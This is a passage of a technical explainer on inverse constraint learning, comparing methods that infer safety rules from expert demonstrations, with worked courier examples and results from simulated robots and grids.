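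Averaging is a compromise, because the lemma proves only that at least one step of the variant breaks the rule, while the average counts every step as partly at fault. Zhang and colleagues defend this by checking the variants against the true rules, which the program was not given. Depending on the task, 75 to 100 per cent of the states along the kept variants were forbidden. The errors were concentrated where a rule takes time to break. For example, HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, must not go back beyond a certain position, and changing its actions alters its speed before its position. At the last step, 83 per cent of the variants kept for this task were breaking the rule, but none broke it at the first step, so the average wrongly counted the first steps as well.

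The KKT conditions partly correct for this overreach. Zhang and colleagues trained the network with each source of evidence alone and with both together. They then measured the share of steps that the learned rule would permit in a separate set of mixed-quality recordings.

| Simulated robot and rule | True rule | Better-scoring variants only | KKT conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
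| Four-legged, joint-speed limit | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot-angle limit | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah, position limit | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

A network trained only on the variants classifies every state as forbidden, because nothing in its training marks any state as permitted. Its scores still rank forbidden states above permitted ones fairly well, but its training provides no threshold for separating them. Using the KKT conditions alone usually permits too much, because they apply only to states the expert visited. Using both gets closer to the true rule on average, though the result is too strict on all five tasks.

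A method that permits about the right share of steps may still permit the wrong ones. If we pick one forbidden and one permitted state at random, the combined method scores the forbidden one higher 99 per cent of the time for HalfCheetah but only 60 per cent for the hopper, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The results are easiest to see in four simulated mazes, where the learned rule can be drawn as a map. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap, the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions divided by their combined area. A perfect map scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, the main rival method, and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method that they adapted to produce a map. Both rivals also learned from recordings of inferior behaviour. Every method's map marked the highest-scoring 15 per cent of the maze as forbidden, so the comparison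 tests whether each method locates the forbidden region correctly, but not whether it estimates the region's size correctly.

On the five robot tasks, violations fell most compared with ICSDICE for the four-legged robot with a speed limit, from 87.5 violating steps in every 1,000 to 2.8, or 96.8 per cent. They fell least for HalfCheetah, from 83.0 to 54.3, or 34.6 per cent. Zhang and colleagues point out that moving faster earns more reward on the speed-limit tasks, so better-scoring variants tend to exceed the limit. That can't be the whole explanation, because the walker also has a speed limit and still broke it on 74.3 steps in 1,000.

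The same work includes a separate method for rules whose form the observer already knows except for a single number. It fits the KKT conditions to one demonstration using an integer program and the learned dynamics, without any better-scoring variants. For HalfCheetah, whose true limit is a position of −3.0, it estimated −2.98. For BlockedAnt, a four-legged robot with the same limit in this test, it estimated −2.05, which would forbid almost a full unit of permitted ground. Zhang and colleagues link the error to a demonstration that satisfied the KKT conditions less well. The method can't forbid a place the expert visited, so the BlockedAnt expert must have stayed on the near side of about −2.05. When an expert never reaches the limit, the observer has little evidence of where it is. A version of ICSDICE given the same form estimated −3.99 for BlockedAnt, a more dangerous error because it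 would permit almost a full unit of forbidden ground.

### Places from which the rule can no longer be kept

After locating the edge, we still have to work out what it encloses. For the forest driver, it could be a tree or the backward reachable tube, which also includes the positions from which hitting a tree is inevitable.

Qadri and colleagues first prove that you can't tell from safe driving whether the driver was avoiding the trees or the tube. A driver inside the tube will hit a tree whatever happens next, so a driver who never hits trees never enters the tube. The tube also contains the trees, so a driver who never enters the tube never hits one. The two rules permit exactly the same ways of driving, so the best way to drive is the same under both.

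The second proof shows why a learning program ends up with the tube. Qadri and colleagues compare the expert with a learner who pursues the same reward under no rules, and assume that both behave with enough randomness to visit, sooner or later, every state open to them. The best possible classifier for telling their states apart gives each state s the score

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

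where ρ is how often each of them visits the state. The score is infinite exactly where the expert never goes, which is the whole tube.

This is compatible with the theorem that only the edge of a forbidden region is certain, because the two results make different assumptions about the expert. Chou and colleagues assume the expert takes a best path, which may leave most permitted states unvisited, so a state's absence from the demonstrations is little evidence that it is forbidden. Qadri and colleagues assume the expert would eventually visit every permitted state, so any state that never appears must be forbidden, whether it is at the edge of the region or deep inside it. They acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee in practice and suggest using many different tasks to cover the permitted states. In their experiment, about 200 tasks still left some parts poorly covered, which caused errors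 in the learned zone.

The 2018 method is less likely to confuse the tube with the trees, because it compares complete trajectories that obey the vehicle's physics. Any such trajectory that enters the tube goes on to hit a tree, so a rule against hitting trees always explains why the expert didn't take it. As long as the recorded points include the collision, the program can't prove that the ground in front of a tree is itself forbidden. It can prove that the ground is permitted only if a demonstration crosses it.

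Qadri and colleagues think researchers overlooked the difference because they usually tested on agile simulated robots, whose learned zones look like the obstacles themselves.

Transfer can make an agile robot too cautious, and it can do the same to a clumsy robot that inherits its zone from a moderately agile one. The zone already includes a margin, but the clumsy robot's planner treats the whole zone as an obstacle and adds its own stopping distance around it. If two trees stand close together, the enlarged zones could leave no permitted route between the trees, even though the robot could have driven through safely.

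Qadri and colleagues compare the tube to a value function, which gives the total future reward from each state. Each makes planning easier for the machine it describes but is hard to reuse on another. The researchers suggest that rules might transfer better if the program learned them from features that don't depend on how a vehicle moves, rather than from raw positions and headings.

When the robot stays the same, the tube can be more useful than the rule behind it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses it to build a *safety filter*, a program that changes a controller's commands as little as possible to keep the robot safe. The filter has to keep the robot out of states that make a collision unavoidable, because reacting only to the collision itself would be too late. Yang and Sibai compare the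 expert with a reference controller that pursues the task but ignores safety, and learn which states the expert avoided. They then use the learned rule to label simulated trajectories as safe or unsafe, and train the filter on them. In four simulated systems, including a car and a quadcopter, the filters performed about as well as filters trained on the true labels.

This works only if the expert follows the reference controller whenever it is safe to do so. Yang and Sibai warn that otherwise the program may mark safe states the expert skipped as unsafe. For example, a driver who takes the longer side of a clearing out of habit could teach the filter to keep the car off the shorter side.

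## Choosing among rival rules without forbidding everything unseen

The courier's refusals of A and B leave two possible rules: either only the park is closed, or both the park and the tunnel are. Scobee and Sastry point out that the 2018 method of Chou and colleagues gives no principled way to choose between such rules. It can also eliminate a rule because of a single refusal, which is safe only if the courier never takes a worse route by accident. Scobee and Sastry instead calculate how likely the observed choices would be under each rule and prefer the rule that makes them most likely.

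### A model of an imperfect expert

They use the *softmax choice model*, which assumes that an option's probability grows exponentially with its reward. For a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ),

P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z  if the rules permit ξ, and 0 if they don't

Z = Σ e^(βR(ξ′)), summing over every permitted trajectory ξ′

Dividing by Z, the normalising sum, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the expert picks better options. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as β grows the expert gets closer to always taking the best option. An observer who sets β too high will treat each refusal of a better option as stronger evidence of a rule than it is.

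With β = 1, each extra point of score makes a route about 2.72 times as likely. The courier's four routes have weights of e³, e², e and 1, or 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 31.19. If there is no rule, the probability of C is 2.72 divided by 31.19, or 0.087. A rule removes the weights of the routes it forbids from the sum and doesn't change the others, so every remaining route becomes more likely.

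| Rule | Routes left | Z | Probability of choosing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | A, B, C, D | 31.19 | 0.087 |
| No tunnel | A, C | 22.80 | 0.119 |
| No park | C, D | 3.72 | 0.731 |
| Neither | C | 2.72 | 1 |

One trip along C is about 8.4 times as likely under a park ban as under no rule. Five independent trips along C favour the park ban over no rule by about 41,550 to 1, which is that ratio raised to the fifth power. The same five trips favour a tunnel ban over no rule by less than 5 to 1.

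The five trips count as separate evidence only if the courier chose the route independently each time. If the courier chose C on the first day and has followed it out of habit since, the five trips are closer to one observation, and the ratio is still only about 8.4 to 1.

### The rule that removes the most probability

We can find the likeliest rule without working out a separate probability for every choice. For N demonstrations, all of which the rule permits,

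P(demonstrations | rule) = Π e^(βR(ξᵢ)) / Z(rule)ᴺ

where Π multiplies over the demonstrations. The top of the fraction is the same under every rule, so the likeliest rule is the one with the smallest Z. Let m be the probability that an expert under no rule would take one of the options this rule forbids. Removing those options shrinks Z by a factor of 1 − m, so for a single trip along C,

P(C | rule) = P(C | no rule) / (1 − m)

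A courier under no rule would take A or B with probability 0.881. A park ban removes both, which raises the probability of C from 0.087 to 0.087/0.119, or 0.731. A tunnel ban removes B and D, which together have a probability of only 0.269.

Scobee and Sastry's central result is that the most likely constraint removes as much probability as possible from the options the expert didn't take, without ruling out any demonstration. High-reward options hold most of the probability, so ruling out better options the expert passed up counts heavily, while ruling out a move that hardly anyone would make adds almost nothing. Because the constraint must allow every demonstration, a single recorded trip through the park gives any rule that closes the park a probability of zero.

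A grid has far too many trajectories to add up one by one, so Scobee and Sastry's program works forward through time and calculates, for each cell, action or other feature, what share of unconstrained trajectories would include it at least once. That share is the m for a rule forbidding that feature.

The formula is exact only when the outcome of every action is certain. Otherwise it would treat a lucky outcome as the expert's choice. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) handle chance by applying the softmax model to each action in turn, based on what the expert could expect to follow from it. They also allow for rules that cap the probability of entering a dangerous state, since an expert on slippery ground can't always reduce that probability to zero.

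### Why the strictest rule always wins

The rule that closes both the park and the tunnel makes C certain, so it has the highest likelihood in the table. Its likelihood ratio against the park ban is 1.4 to 1 after one trip, 4.8 to 1 after five and 23 to 1 after ten.

Some of this is real evidence, because if the tunnel were open and β were 1, the courier would take D on 27 per cent of trips and would have only a 4 per cent chance of not using the tunnel in ten trips. But the stricter rule was already ahead after one trip, when the observer had hardly any reason to suspect that the tunnel was forbidden. It was ahead because forbidding an option the expert hasn't taken always makes Z smaller, however few demonstrations there are.

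Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that a program that can choose any combination of constraints will always forbid every state-action pair missing from the demonstrations. That is the mistake of treating every route the courier didn't take as forbidden. McPherson and colleagues prove a similar result for rules that cap a probability. Lowering the cap never makes the demonstrations less likely, as long as it doesn't rule any of them out. Their program therefore sets each cap about as low as the demonstrations allow.

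### Keeping the rule small

An observer can narrow the choice by comparing only a short list of plausible rules. If the observer knows that the city closes parks but never tunnels, they can infer the park ban. Kim and colleagues had some success with this approach on a simulated four-legged robot. They considered only rules that were linear in the robot's velocity in one test, and only rules that were linear in its position in another. Both times, the program converged on the true limit from a single task. However, a short list doesn't help if it omits the true rule, and the demonstrations may not reveal the omission.

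An observer can also start with a *prior*, a probability for each rule before seeing any demonstrations. Scobee and Sastry treat all rules as equally probable at the start, so their ranking depends on likelihood alone. Suppose instead that the observer gives the park and the tunnel each a 1 in 20 chance of being closed, independently of each other. Then closing both is initially 19 times less probable than closing only the park. After five trips along C, the likelihood favors the stricter rule by 4.8 to 1, but the park ban alone is still about 4 times as probable. After ten trips, the stricter rule is slightly more probable. That seems reasonable, because by then a courier who was free to use the tunnel would probably have used it.

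The same prior hardly weakens the case for a park ban, which five trips still favour over no rule by about 2,200 to 1.

A size penalty works similarly, by subtracting from a rule's score for each thing it forbids. Scoring every combination is difficult because there are so many. A nine-by-nine grid has 2⁸¹ possible sets of forbidden cells, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, before counting any rules about actions.

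Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building the rule *greedily*, starting with no constraints. In each round, their program adds the single cell, action or feature that removes the most remaining probability without forbidding a demonstration. It stops when the improvement falls below a threshold. This search can miss the best combination, but they prove that after two rounds it has removed at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best pair of constraints would, and that this figure never falls below about 63 per cent, however many rounds there are.

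The program measures improvement by the fall in *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is how far the predicted behaviour is from the demonstrated behaviour. For a courier who always takes C, the divergence is −ln P(C), which is 2.44 with no rule, 0.31 with the park closed and 0 with the park and tunnel both closed. Closing the park therefore lowers it by 2.13, and closing the tunnel as well lowers it by another 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the program would close only the park. With a threshold of 0.1, the value Scobee and Sastry chose for their experiments, it would close the tunnel too.

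They chose KL divergence because it depends on the proportions of different trajectories in the data and not on how many there are, so one threshold can serve for small and large sets of demonstrations. But one trip along C and a thousand trips along C give the same divergence, so the program would infer the same rule from both, even though a thousand trips that never use the tunnel are much better evidence that it is closed.

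### Tests on grids and on a real floor

Scobee and Sastry measured the share of inferred constraints that were false on their nine-by-nine grid, using different thresholds and numbers of demonstrations. They averaged each result over ten random sets of demonstrations. The share was higher with lower thresholds and fewer demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred rules could match the recorded behaviour very closely even though many of them were false, so a good fit to the demonstrations is weak evidence that the rules are correct.

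It can be hard to tell when to stop adding constraints. McPherson and colleagues used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10 per cent chance of slipping in some other direction. The first three constraints made the demonstrations far more likely, and the gains dropped off after the fourth, although the fifth was also real. The sixth was false. It lay at the edge of the area the demonstrations had covered, while the real constraints still to be found lay outside that area.

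A recent paper, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, uses the same kind of greedy search and has the same problem. Given 20 demonstrations on a six-by-six grid, its program found the forbidden water tiles but also marked as forbidden several ordinary tiles that no expert had happened to visit. Across 50 sets of demonstrations, it found about 95 per cent of the forbidden tiles on average, and about 13 per cent of the tiles it marked were open. False constraints were slightly more common on larger grids, where 20 demonstrations cover a smaller share of the tiles.

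Scobee and Sastry also tested their method on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square. They had already estimated the walkers' reward, which was based on distance, from recordings of the same walk without the obstacle. The program correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle of the floor. It marked only some of the cells under the obstacle as blocked, but enough to make a path through the rest unlikely. It also marked three cells of open floor. Lowering the threshold would have marked more of the cells under the obstacle, but might also have marked more open floor.

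### Alternating between planning and revising

A greedy search needs a finite list of things it could forbid, which doesn't exist for a robot moving through continuous space. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list with a neural network that gives every state-action pair a score ζ between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. A trajectory's score is the product of its steps' scores.

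When planning, it trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible while keeping to the current scores. When revising, it changes the network in the direction

average of ∇log ζ(expert's trajectories) − average of ∇log ζ(planned trajectories)

This raises the scores of the expert's steps and lowers those of the planned steps. If the expert and the planner take a step equally often, the two effects cancel, so scores fall mainly for steps that the planner takes and the expert doesn't. The second average comes from the normalising sum, Z. The program can't add up every possible trajectory in a continuous space, so it estimates the effect on Z from a sample of planned trajectories.

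Planning takes much longer than revising the rule, so the program reuses each batch of planned trajectories for several revisions, reweighting them as the scores change. It plans again when the revised rule differs too much from the one used to plan that batch. To limit over-forbidding, Malik and colleagues add a penalty that pulls all the scores towards 1, so that the network forbids only what is necessary to explain the demonstrations.

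The first test of the method used a small racetrack where a vehicle earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a tile with a dollar sign. A program given no rule stepped back and forth on one tile and collected more points than the expert, who drove around the track as intended. After learning from the expert, the program drove around the track too. The method also matched the experts on two simulated robots that had to stay out of the area behind a line.

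A rival method based on imitation did equally well on all of these tests. The two methods differed only when Malik and colleagues transferred the rules learned from the four-legged robot to a robot that moved in circles and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both robots performed at expert level with Malik and colleagues' rule. With the imitation method's rule, neither robot broke the true constraint, but both earned less reward than a robot that ignored the constraint. A simple classifier trained to tell expert behaviour from unconstrained behaviour failed in the same way. Malik and colleagues conclude that the two rival rules forbade too much. An overly strict rule may not hurt performance on the task it was learned from, because the expert has already shown a permitted way of doing that task.

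We can't tell how much of the success was due to the penalty on strictness. When Malik and colleagues removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered, they removed the reweighting and the limit on how far the rule could move between plans, but not the penalty.

The loop also has a practical drawback. While the inferred rule is still wrong, the planner will try actions that break the true one. This is harmless in a simulator, but Zhang and colleagues consider it unacceptable where safety is critical.

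*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar loop but aims for a constraint that is, with a chosen level of confidence, at least as strict as the true one. Accepting the risk of excess strictness makes sense for a robot near people, where a needless detour does much less harm than a collision.

### Judging each state separately

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trace some of the excess caution to how Malik and colleagues score whole trajectories. The program multiplies the scores of all the steps, so one unfamiliar step can make an entire trajectory look forbidden, and a robot that has strayed once has little to gain from returning to safety. Small doubts also build up, so a run of 100 steps that each score 0.99 scores only 0.37 as a whole. Papadopoulos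 and Vouros also see the opposite risk, that a large enough reward can lead the robot through states whose safety is very uncertain.

Their method, SafeQIL, evaluates each state separately. It uses *Q-values*, which estimate the total future reward from taking an action in a given state and continuing from there. A second network estimates how likely it is that a state comes from the demonstrations. The more familiar a state looks, the more the program learns from the ordinary task reward. In unfamiliar states, it replaces that reward with a penalty that grows as the state looks less like those the expert visited. It also discourages the Q-value there from rising above an estimate taken from the closest demonstrated state. An action that leads back to familiar states can still have a fairly high value, so the robot can learn to recover.

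SafeQIL never produces an explicit constraint, so it avoids having to choose among rival rules but leaves no rule to read or transfer.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated tasks, using 40 demonstrations per task that a person recorded with a keyboard. They compared it with several other programs, including VICRL, a version of the alternating method that infers a probability distribution over constraints, and SAC-GAIL, which mainly imitates. Each entry below gives the average reward, then the average safety cost, which adds up violations over an episode.

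| Task | Ignoring safety | SafeQIL | VICRL | SAC-GAIL | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | 7.5 / 0 |

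They rank the programs by how much safety each one gains relative to the reward it loses, adjusted for variation between training runs. On that measure, SafeQIL comes first on the goal and button tasks and second on the other two. Without the adjustment, SAC-GAIL is slightly ahead on the button task. SafeQIL avoids reward losses as severe as VICRL's worst, but its own reward is negative on two tasks that the expert completed without any violations. It balances reward and safety better than most of its rivals, but is still far from the expert on both in three of the four tasks.

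When Papadopoulos and Vouros repeated two of the tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, almost every program generally got worse. They suspect that the person's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so the larger sets contained conflicting ways of handling similar situations. They haven't tested this, but it would explain why more demonstrations reduced the number of false constraints in Scobee and Sastry's grid, where all the demonstrations came from one simulated expert whose way of choosing never changed.

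### Watching several tasks

More recordings of the same job may never show whether the tunnel is closed, but a single trip on a different job could. Suppose the courier gets a second delivery, for which the tunnel scores 3 and the main road scores 1. If the courier takes the tunnel, the stricter rule, which closes both the park and the tunnel, is ruled out. If the courier takes the main road, the trip favours the stricter rule over the park ban by 8.4 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 for a trip on the original job.

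Kim and colleagues build their method on this idea. They describe constraint inference as a game between two parts of the same program, a policy player and a constraint player. The policy player searches for the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows. The constraint player then searches for the constraint that penalises this behaviour most heavily compared with the expert's. With a single task, the game has the same problem as maximum likelihood. Policy learners usually get a small bonus for varied behaviour, so they visit every state they can reach at least occasionally. The constraint player can then do best by forbidding every state that the expert didn't visit.

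With K tasks there are K policies, each pursuing its own reward, and one constraint that applies to all of them. The constraint player chooses the cost c that maximises

Σₖ [ J(πₖ, c) − J(πₖᴱ, c) ]

where πₖ is the learner's policy for task k, πₖᴱ is the expert's, and J is the expected total cost of following a policy. It considers only constraints that every expert satisfies. A place that looks forbidden in nine tasks is therefore open if the expert crosses it in the tenth. The method assumes that the same rules apply in every task and that the observer knows each task's reward.

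Kim and colleagues prove that the constraint can be recovered exactly from as many different optimal experts as there are state-action pairs. On a five-by-five grid with eight moves, that could mean 200 experts. Each expert must be one who could earn more reward by breaking the constraint, and no expert's policy can be a blend of the others' policies. If we describe each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, the constraint is a flat boundary between safe and unsafe policies. Fixing that boundary in 200 dimensions takes 200 separate points, one from each expert.

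A weaker guarantee requires only that the tasks be a random sample of the jobs the robot will do later. With enough tasks, the learned constraint will lead to nearly as much reward and safety as the expert achieves, on average over new tasks. The number of tasks required grows with the square of the length of a task, but only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so squaring the number of candidates roughly doubles the number of tasks. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the robot may still do badly on an unusual job.

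Kim and colleagues tested the method in a simulated maze, using ten tasks that gave a four-legged robot different starting points or destinations. The robot could walk through the walls, but every step inside one counted as a violation. When the program learned from only one task, it inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. When it learned from all ten together, it matched the experts' reward and safety after one round and approximately recovered the real walls after more rounds.

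Learning a separate constraint from each of the ten tasks and then combining them did not work, whether the researchers averaged the constraints or kept the strictest one at each location. We would expect this if each constraint forbids most of what its own expert didn't do. If only one expert used a corridor, nine constraints would forbid it and one would allow it, so both ways of combining them would tend to forbid it. In joint training, that one expert's crossing is enough to keep the corridor allowed.

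Some researchers accept forbidding too much in return for safety. Kim and colleagues discuss a method by Lindner and colleagues that treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the robot use only mixtures of what the experts did. The method works without knowing the experts' rewards. But the robot can't do anything new, and Kim and colleagues warn that it may perform very badly on an unfamiliar task.

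An observer who can ask for demonstrations can seek a useful variety of tasks instead of waiting for one to turn up. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses demonstrations according to what they would help it learn about the constraint. In the courier's town, a sensible request would be a delivery for which the tunnel is clearly the best route.

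## Telling a rule from a preference

The courier's trip along the main road fits a ban on the park and a strong enough dislike of it equally well. Route A scores only 2 points more than the main road, so any penalty above 2 points for entering the park would make the courier refuse that route. If the courier always takes the best option, an observer who watches only that delivery cannot tell whether the courier dislikes the park by 2.5 points, dislikes it by 50, or is forbidden to enter it.

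In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) concede that it is difficult to tell whether an expert is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Like most researchers in the field, they avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows the reward. If that reward leaves out the courier's dislike of the park, the observer will wrongly infer that the park is banned.

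Liu and colleagues give a small example of why the difference between a rule and a preference matters. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 but passes through a particular state, while the second-shortest path avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the second-shortest path. An observer could conclude that the state is forbidden, or that it carries a penalty of 1 + η, where η is any positive number. Suppose η is 0.5, so the penalty is 1.5, and the reward for the second-shortest path then drops to 9 − 2η, or 8. If the shortest path still earns 10 before the penalty, it earns 8.5 after it, so an observer who inferred a penalty would now go through the state, while one who inferred a rule would still avoid it.

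| | Path through the state | Path avoiding the state |
|---|---|---|
| Old rewards | 10 | 9 |
| Old rewards, after the penalty | 8.5 | 9 |
| New rewards | 10 | 8 |
| New rewards, after the penalty | 8.5 | 8 |

An agent that learned the penalty now goes through the state, and an agent that learned the constraint still avoids it.

The example doesn't show that a constraint is the better guess. If the expert only disliked the state by 1.5 points, the penalty correctly predicts what the expert would do next, and the agent with the constraint takes a worse path unnecessarily. But when the state might be a collision or a cliff edge, that detour is a less serious mistake than entering the state.

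### Rules with an allowance

Gaurav and colleagues study soft constraints, which only have to hold on average. Their example is a limit of 3 units of energy. Three trips that use 2, 2 and 5 units average 3, so they meet the soft constraint, although the last trip would break a hard one. They argue that hard constraints fit poorly wherever chance plays a part. A courier on an electric bike can't promise to stay under 3 units on a day with a strong headwind.

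The program adjusts the costs to make the planner's proposals score higher in cost while keeping the expert's average cost within a fixed cap. An expert may therefore take the restricted action occasionally without refuting the rule.

A soft constraint can look much like a penalty, since both allow occasional visits to places the expert usually avoids. Suppose a courier has ten deliveries, and cutting through the park would save 1 minute on one of them, 2 on another, and so on up to 10. A courier who may use the park on one trip in ten will use it to save the 10 minutes. A courier who may use it freely, but dislikes it as much as losing 9.5 minutes, will do the same.

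If all the savings double, the courier with the allowance still makes one trip through the park. The courier with the dislike makes six, because six of the deliveries now save at least 10 minutes. An observer could still describe the allowance as a penalty, but would have to raise that penalty from 9.5 minutes to between 18 and 20.

For any one task, the best policy under a cap on the cost c is generally also a best policy for the reward r − λc, where λ is the right penalty per unit of cost. The right λ changes with the task, and much of the argument about whether constraints need their own methods is about who adjusts it and when.

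### Can ordinary reward inference do the job?

Many methods of constraint inference solve three problems, one inside another. They search for a constraint, for the price λ that enforces it, and for the best policy at that price:

max over c, max over λ, min over π of [ J(πᴱ, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc) ]

Here πᴱ is the expert's policy, π is the planner's, and J is the expected total of whatever follows the comma. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the search for λ is often unnecessary. If the program can choose any c and any positive multiple of it, it can choose λc directly. The problem then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

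Hugessen and colleagues tested the simpler method on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay within a position limit. With a few modifications, such as a penalty for assigning any cost to the expert's own steps, it earned more reward before its first violation and broke the rules in fewer runs than a standard version of Malik and colleagues' method. Both differences were statistically significant on nearly every summary measure. They don't conclude that the simpler method is always better, because its results varied a lot between training runs and the two methods used different planning algorithms.

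*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that reward inference can fail even in a tiny problem. Suppose the courier has only two roads, and the city lets a courier use each for at most half of all trips, so the only permitted policy is an even split. A reward with no rule can make an even split optimal only if the two roads score the same. But then taking the high street every day is also optimal, and it breaks the city's rule.

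The failure depends on how the planner breaks ties. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts and planners that get a small bonus for varied behaviour, so each problem has only one best policy. They prove that a constrained problem then has the same solution as an unconstrained one with an adjusted reward. A planner with this bonus would split its trips evenly between two equal roads and so obey the rule. They also warn that the adjusted reward may stop working if the rules or the effects of actions change.

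Lindner and colleagues also prove that a single penalty shared between tasks cannot always explain what experts do in both. Suppose both roads are worth 1 on the first job, while on the second the high street is worth 0 and the canal road 1. The city's rule forces an even split between the roads on both jobs. The penalty has to be the same for both roads to explain the split on the first job, but 1 point higher for the canal road to explain it on the second.

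Kim and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect their method, because it scales the learned constraint separately for each task. Here, the program can give the canal road a penalty of 1 and the high street a penalty of 0, then multiply the penalties by 0 on the job where the roads are equal and by 1 on the other. The even split is then optimal on both jobs, but only tied for best, so the objection that a planner might take the high street every day still stands.

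*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between learning a constraint and learning a correction, an amount added to the known reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. Its upper bound on the data required is larger for the constraint by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99. The extra data is used to work out which untaken actions would have earned more than the expert's. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that one method needs more data, but the correction also took fewer rounds to learn in the paper's four grid mazes.

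The advantage reversed when Yue and colleagues changed the mazes. They raised the reward at the goal from 1 to 2, 7, 7 and 15, and doubled the chance of a random move from 5 to 10 per cent. The learned corrections now led the agent into forbidden cells, while with the learned constraints it stayed out and its reward approached the expert's. This is the same problem as in Liu and colleagues' example of two paths, because a penalty large enough to deter the agent when the reward is 1 may be far too small when the reward is 15.

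Yue and colleagues' safety guarantee for the learned constraint applies only to hard constraints, and only to actions that would beat the expert's in both the old and the new setting. Neither method guarantees safety with a soft constraint, though Yue and colleagues argue that a learned cost still works better when the reward changes.

Hugessen and colleagues recommend treating the learned term as a constraint in the new task and finding a new λ, rather than carrying the term over unchanged. They claim that nothing is lost this way. In the example with ten deliveries, this means raising the penalty to 19 minutes when the savings double. The mazes didn't test this approach, so these results don't refute it. Liu and colleagues doubt that it saves much work, because finding the right λ still means solving the constrained problem.

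The two sides seem closer than they first appear. Ordinary reward inference can probably learn the term well enough, at least in simulation. Reusing that term with a fixed weight causes trouble, so a planner on a new task needs to treat it as a limit, and someone has to set that limit.

### When the observer doesn't know the reward

An observer who doesn't know the expert's reward can't tell which of the options the expert passed up were better. A courier may take the main road because it has the best bakery, and some reward like this can explain almost any behaviour without a rule. The observer can still learn from what experts do, provided the experts obey the rules.

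Lindner and colleagues build a method on this, called CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning). Suppose the city caps the share of trips that go through the park, but the observer doesn't know the cap. One law-abiding courier uses the park on 10 per cent of trips and another on 20 per cent. Someone who tosses a coin each morning to decide which of them to copy will use it on 15 per cent, which must also be within the cap. In general, if J(π) is the average cost of a policy, ξ is the cap, and w is the probability of copying π₁ rather than π₂,

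J(mixture) = w J(π₁) + (1 − w) J(π₂) ≤ ξ

because neither J(π₁) nor J(π₂) exceeds ξ. A set that contains every mixture of its members is *convex*. CoCoRL permits the mixtures of the demonstrated policies and nothing else, so everything it permits is safe. The experts don't have to be good at their jobs, as long as they are safe. If the observer has to estimate their average behaviour from a limited number of recordings, the guarantee becomes approximate and holds with high probability.

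CoCoRL also forbids a lot of harmless behaviour. If the true cap is 30 per cent, it still forbids a courier from using the park on 25 per cent of trips. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method could safely allow more on the same evidence, because any policy outside the mixtures would break some possible set of rules under which every demonstration could still have been optimal.

Kim and colleagues' objection that such a learner can't do anything new is a little too harsh. CoCoRL assumes that each rule's cost is a weighted sum of features the observer can measure, such as speed and position. A new policy only has to match the average features of some mixture of the demonstrations. In a driving simulation, CoCoRL learned from cars turning left and right at a junction, then drove straight across it safely. The objection is stronger when the features are very detailed, because matching them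 comes close to copying. Cruder features give the learner more freedom, but the guarantee fails if the rule depends on something they leave out.

CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the planner couldn't find a permitted policy, the car stopped before the junction and earned nothing. Policies from reward inference usually avoided crashes, but they violated the speed limit and the minimum distance to other cars when doing so earned more reward.

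The lost options matter less as the observer sees more tasks. The permitted policies form a shape with flat sides, and if the reward is also a weighted sum of the features, one of the shape's corners is always optimal. Once the experts have demonstrated the corners that matter, CoCoRL loses no reward. But Lindner and colleagues' bound is very conservative. For a shape with 100 corners, it requires about 15,200 demonstrations to bring the chance of losing any reward on a new task down to 5 per cent.

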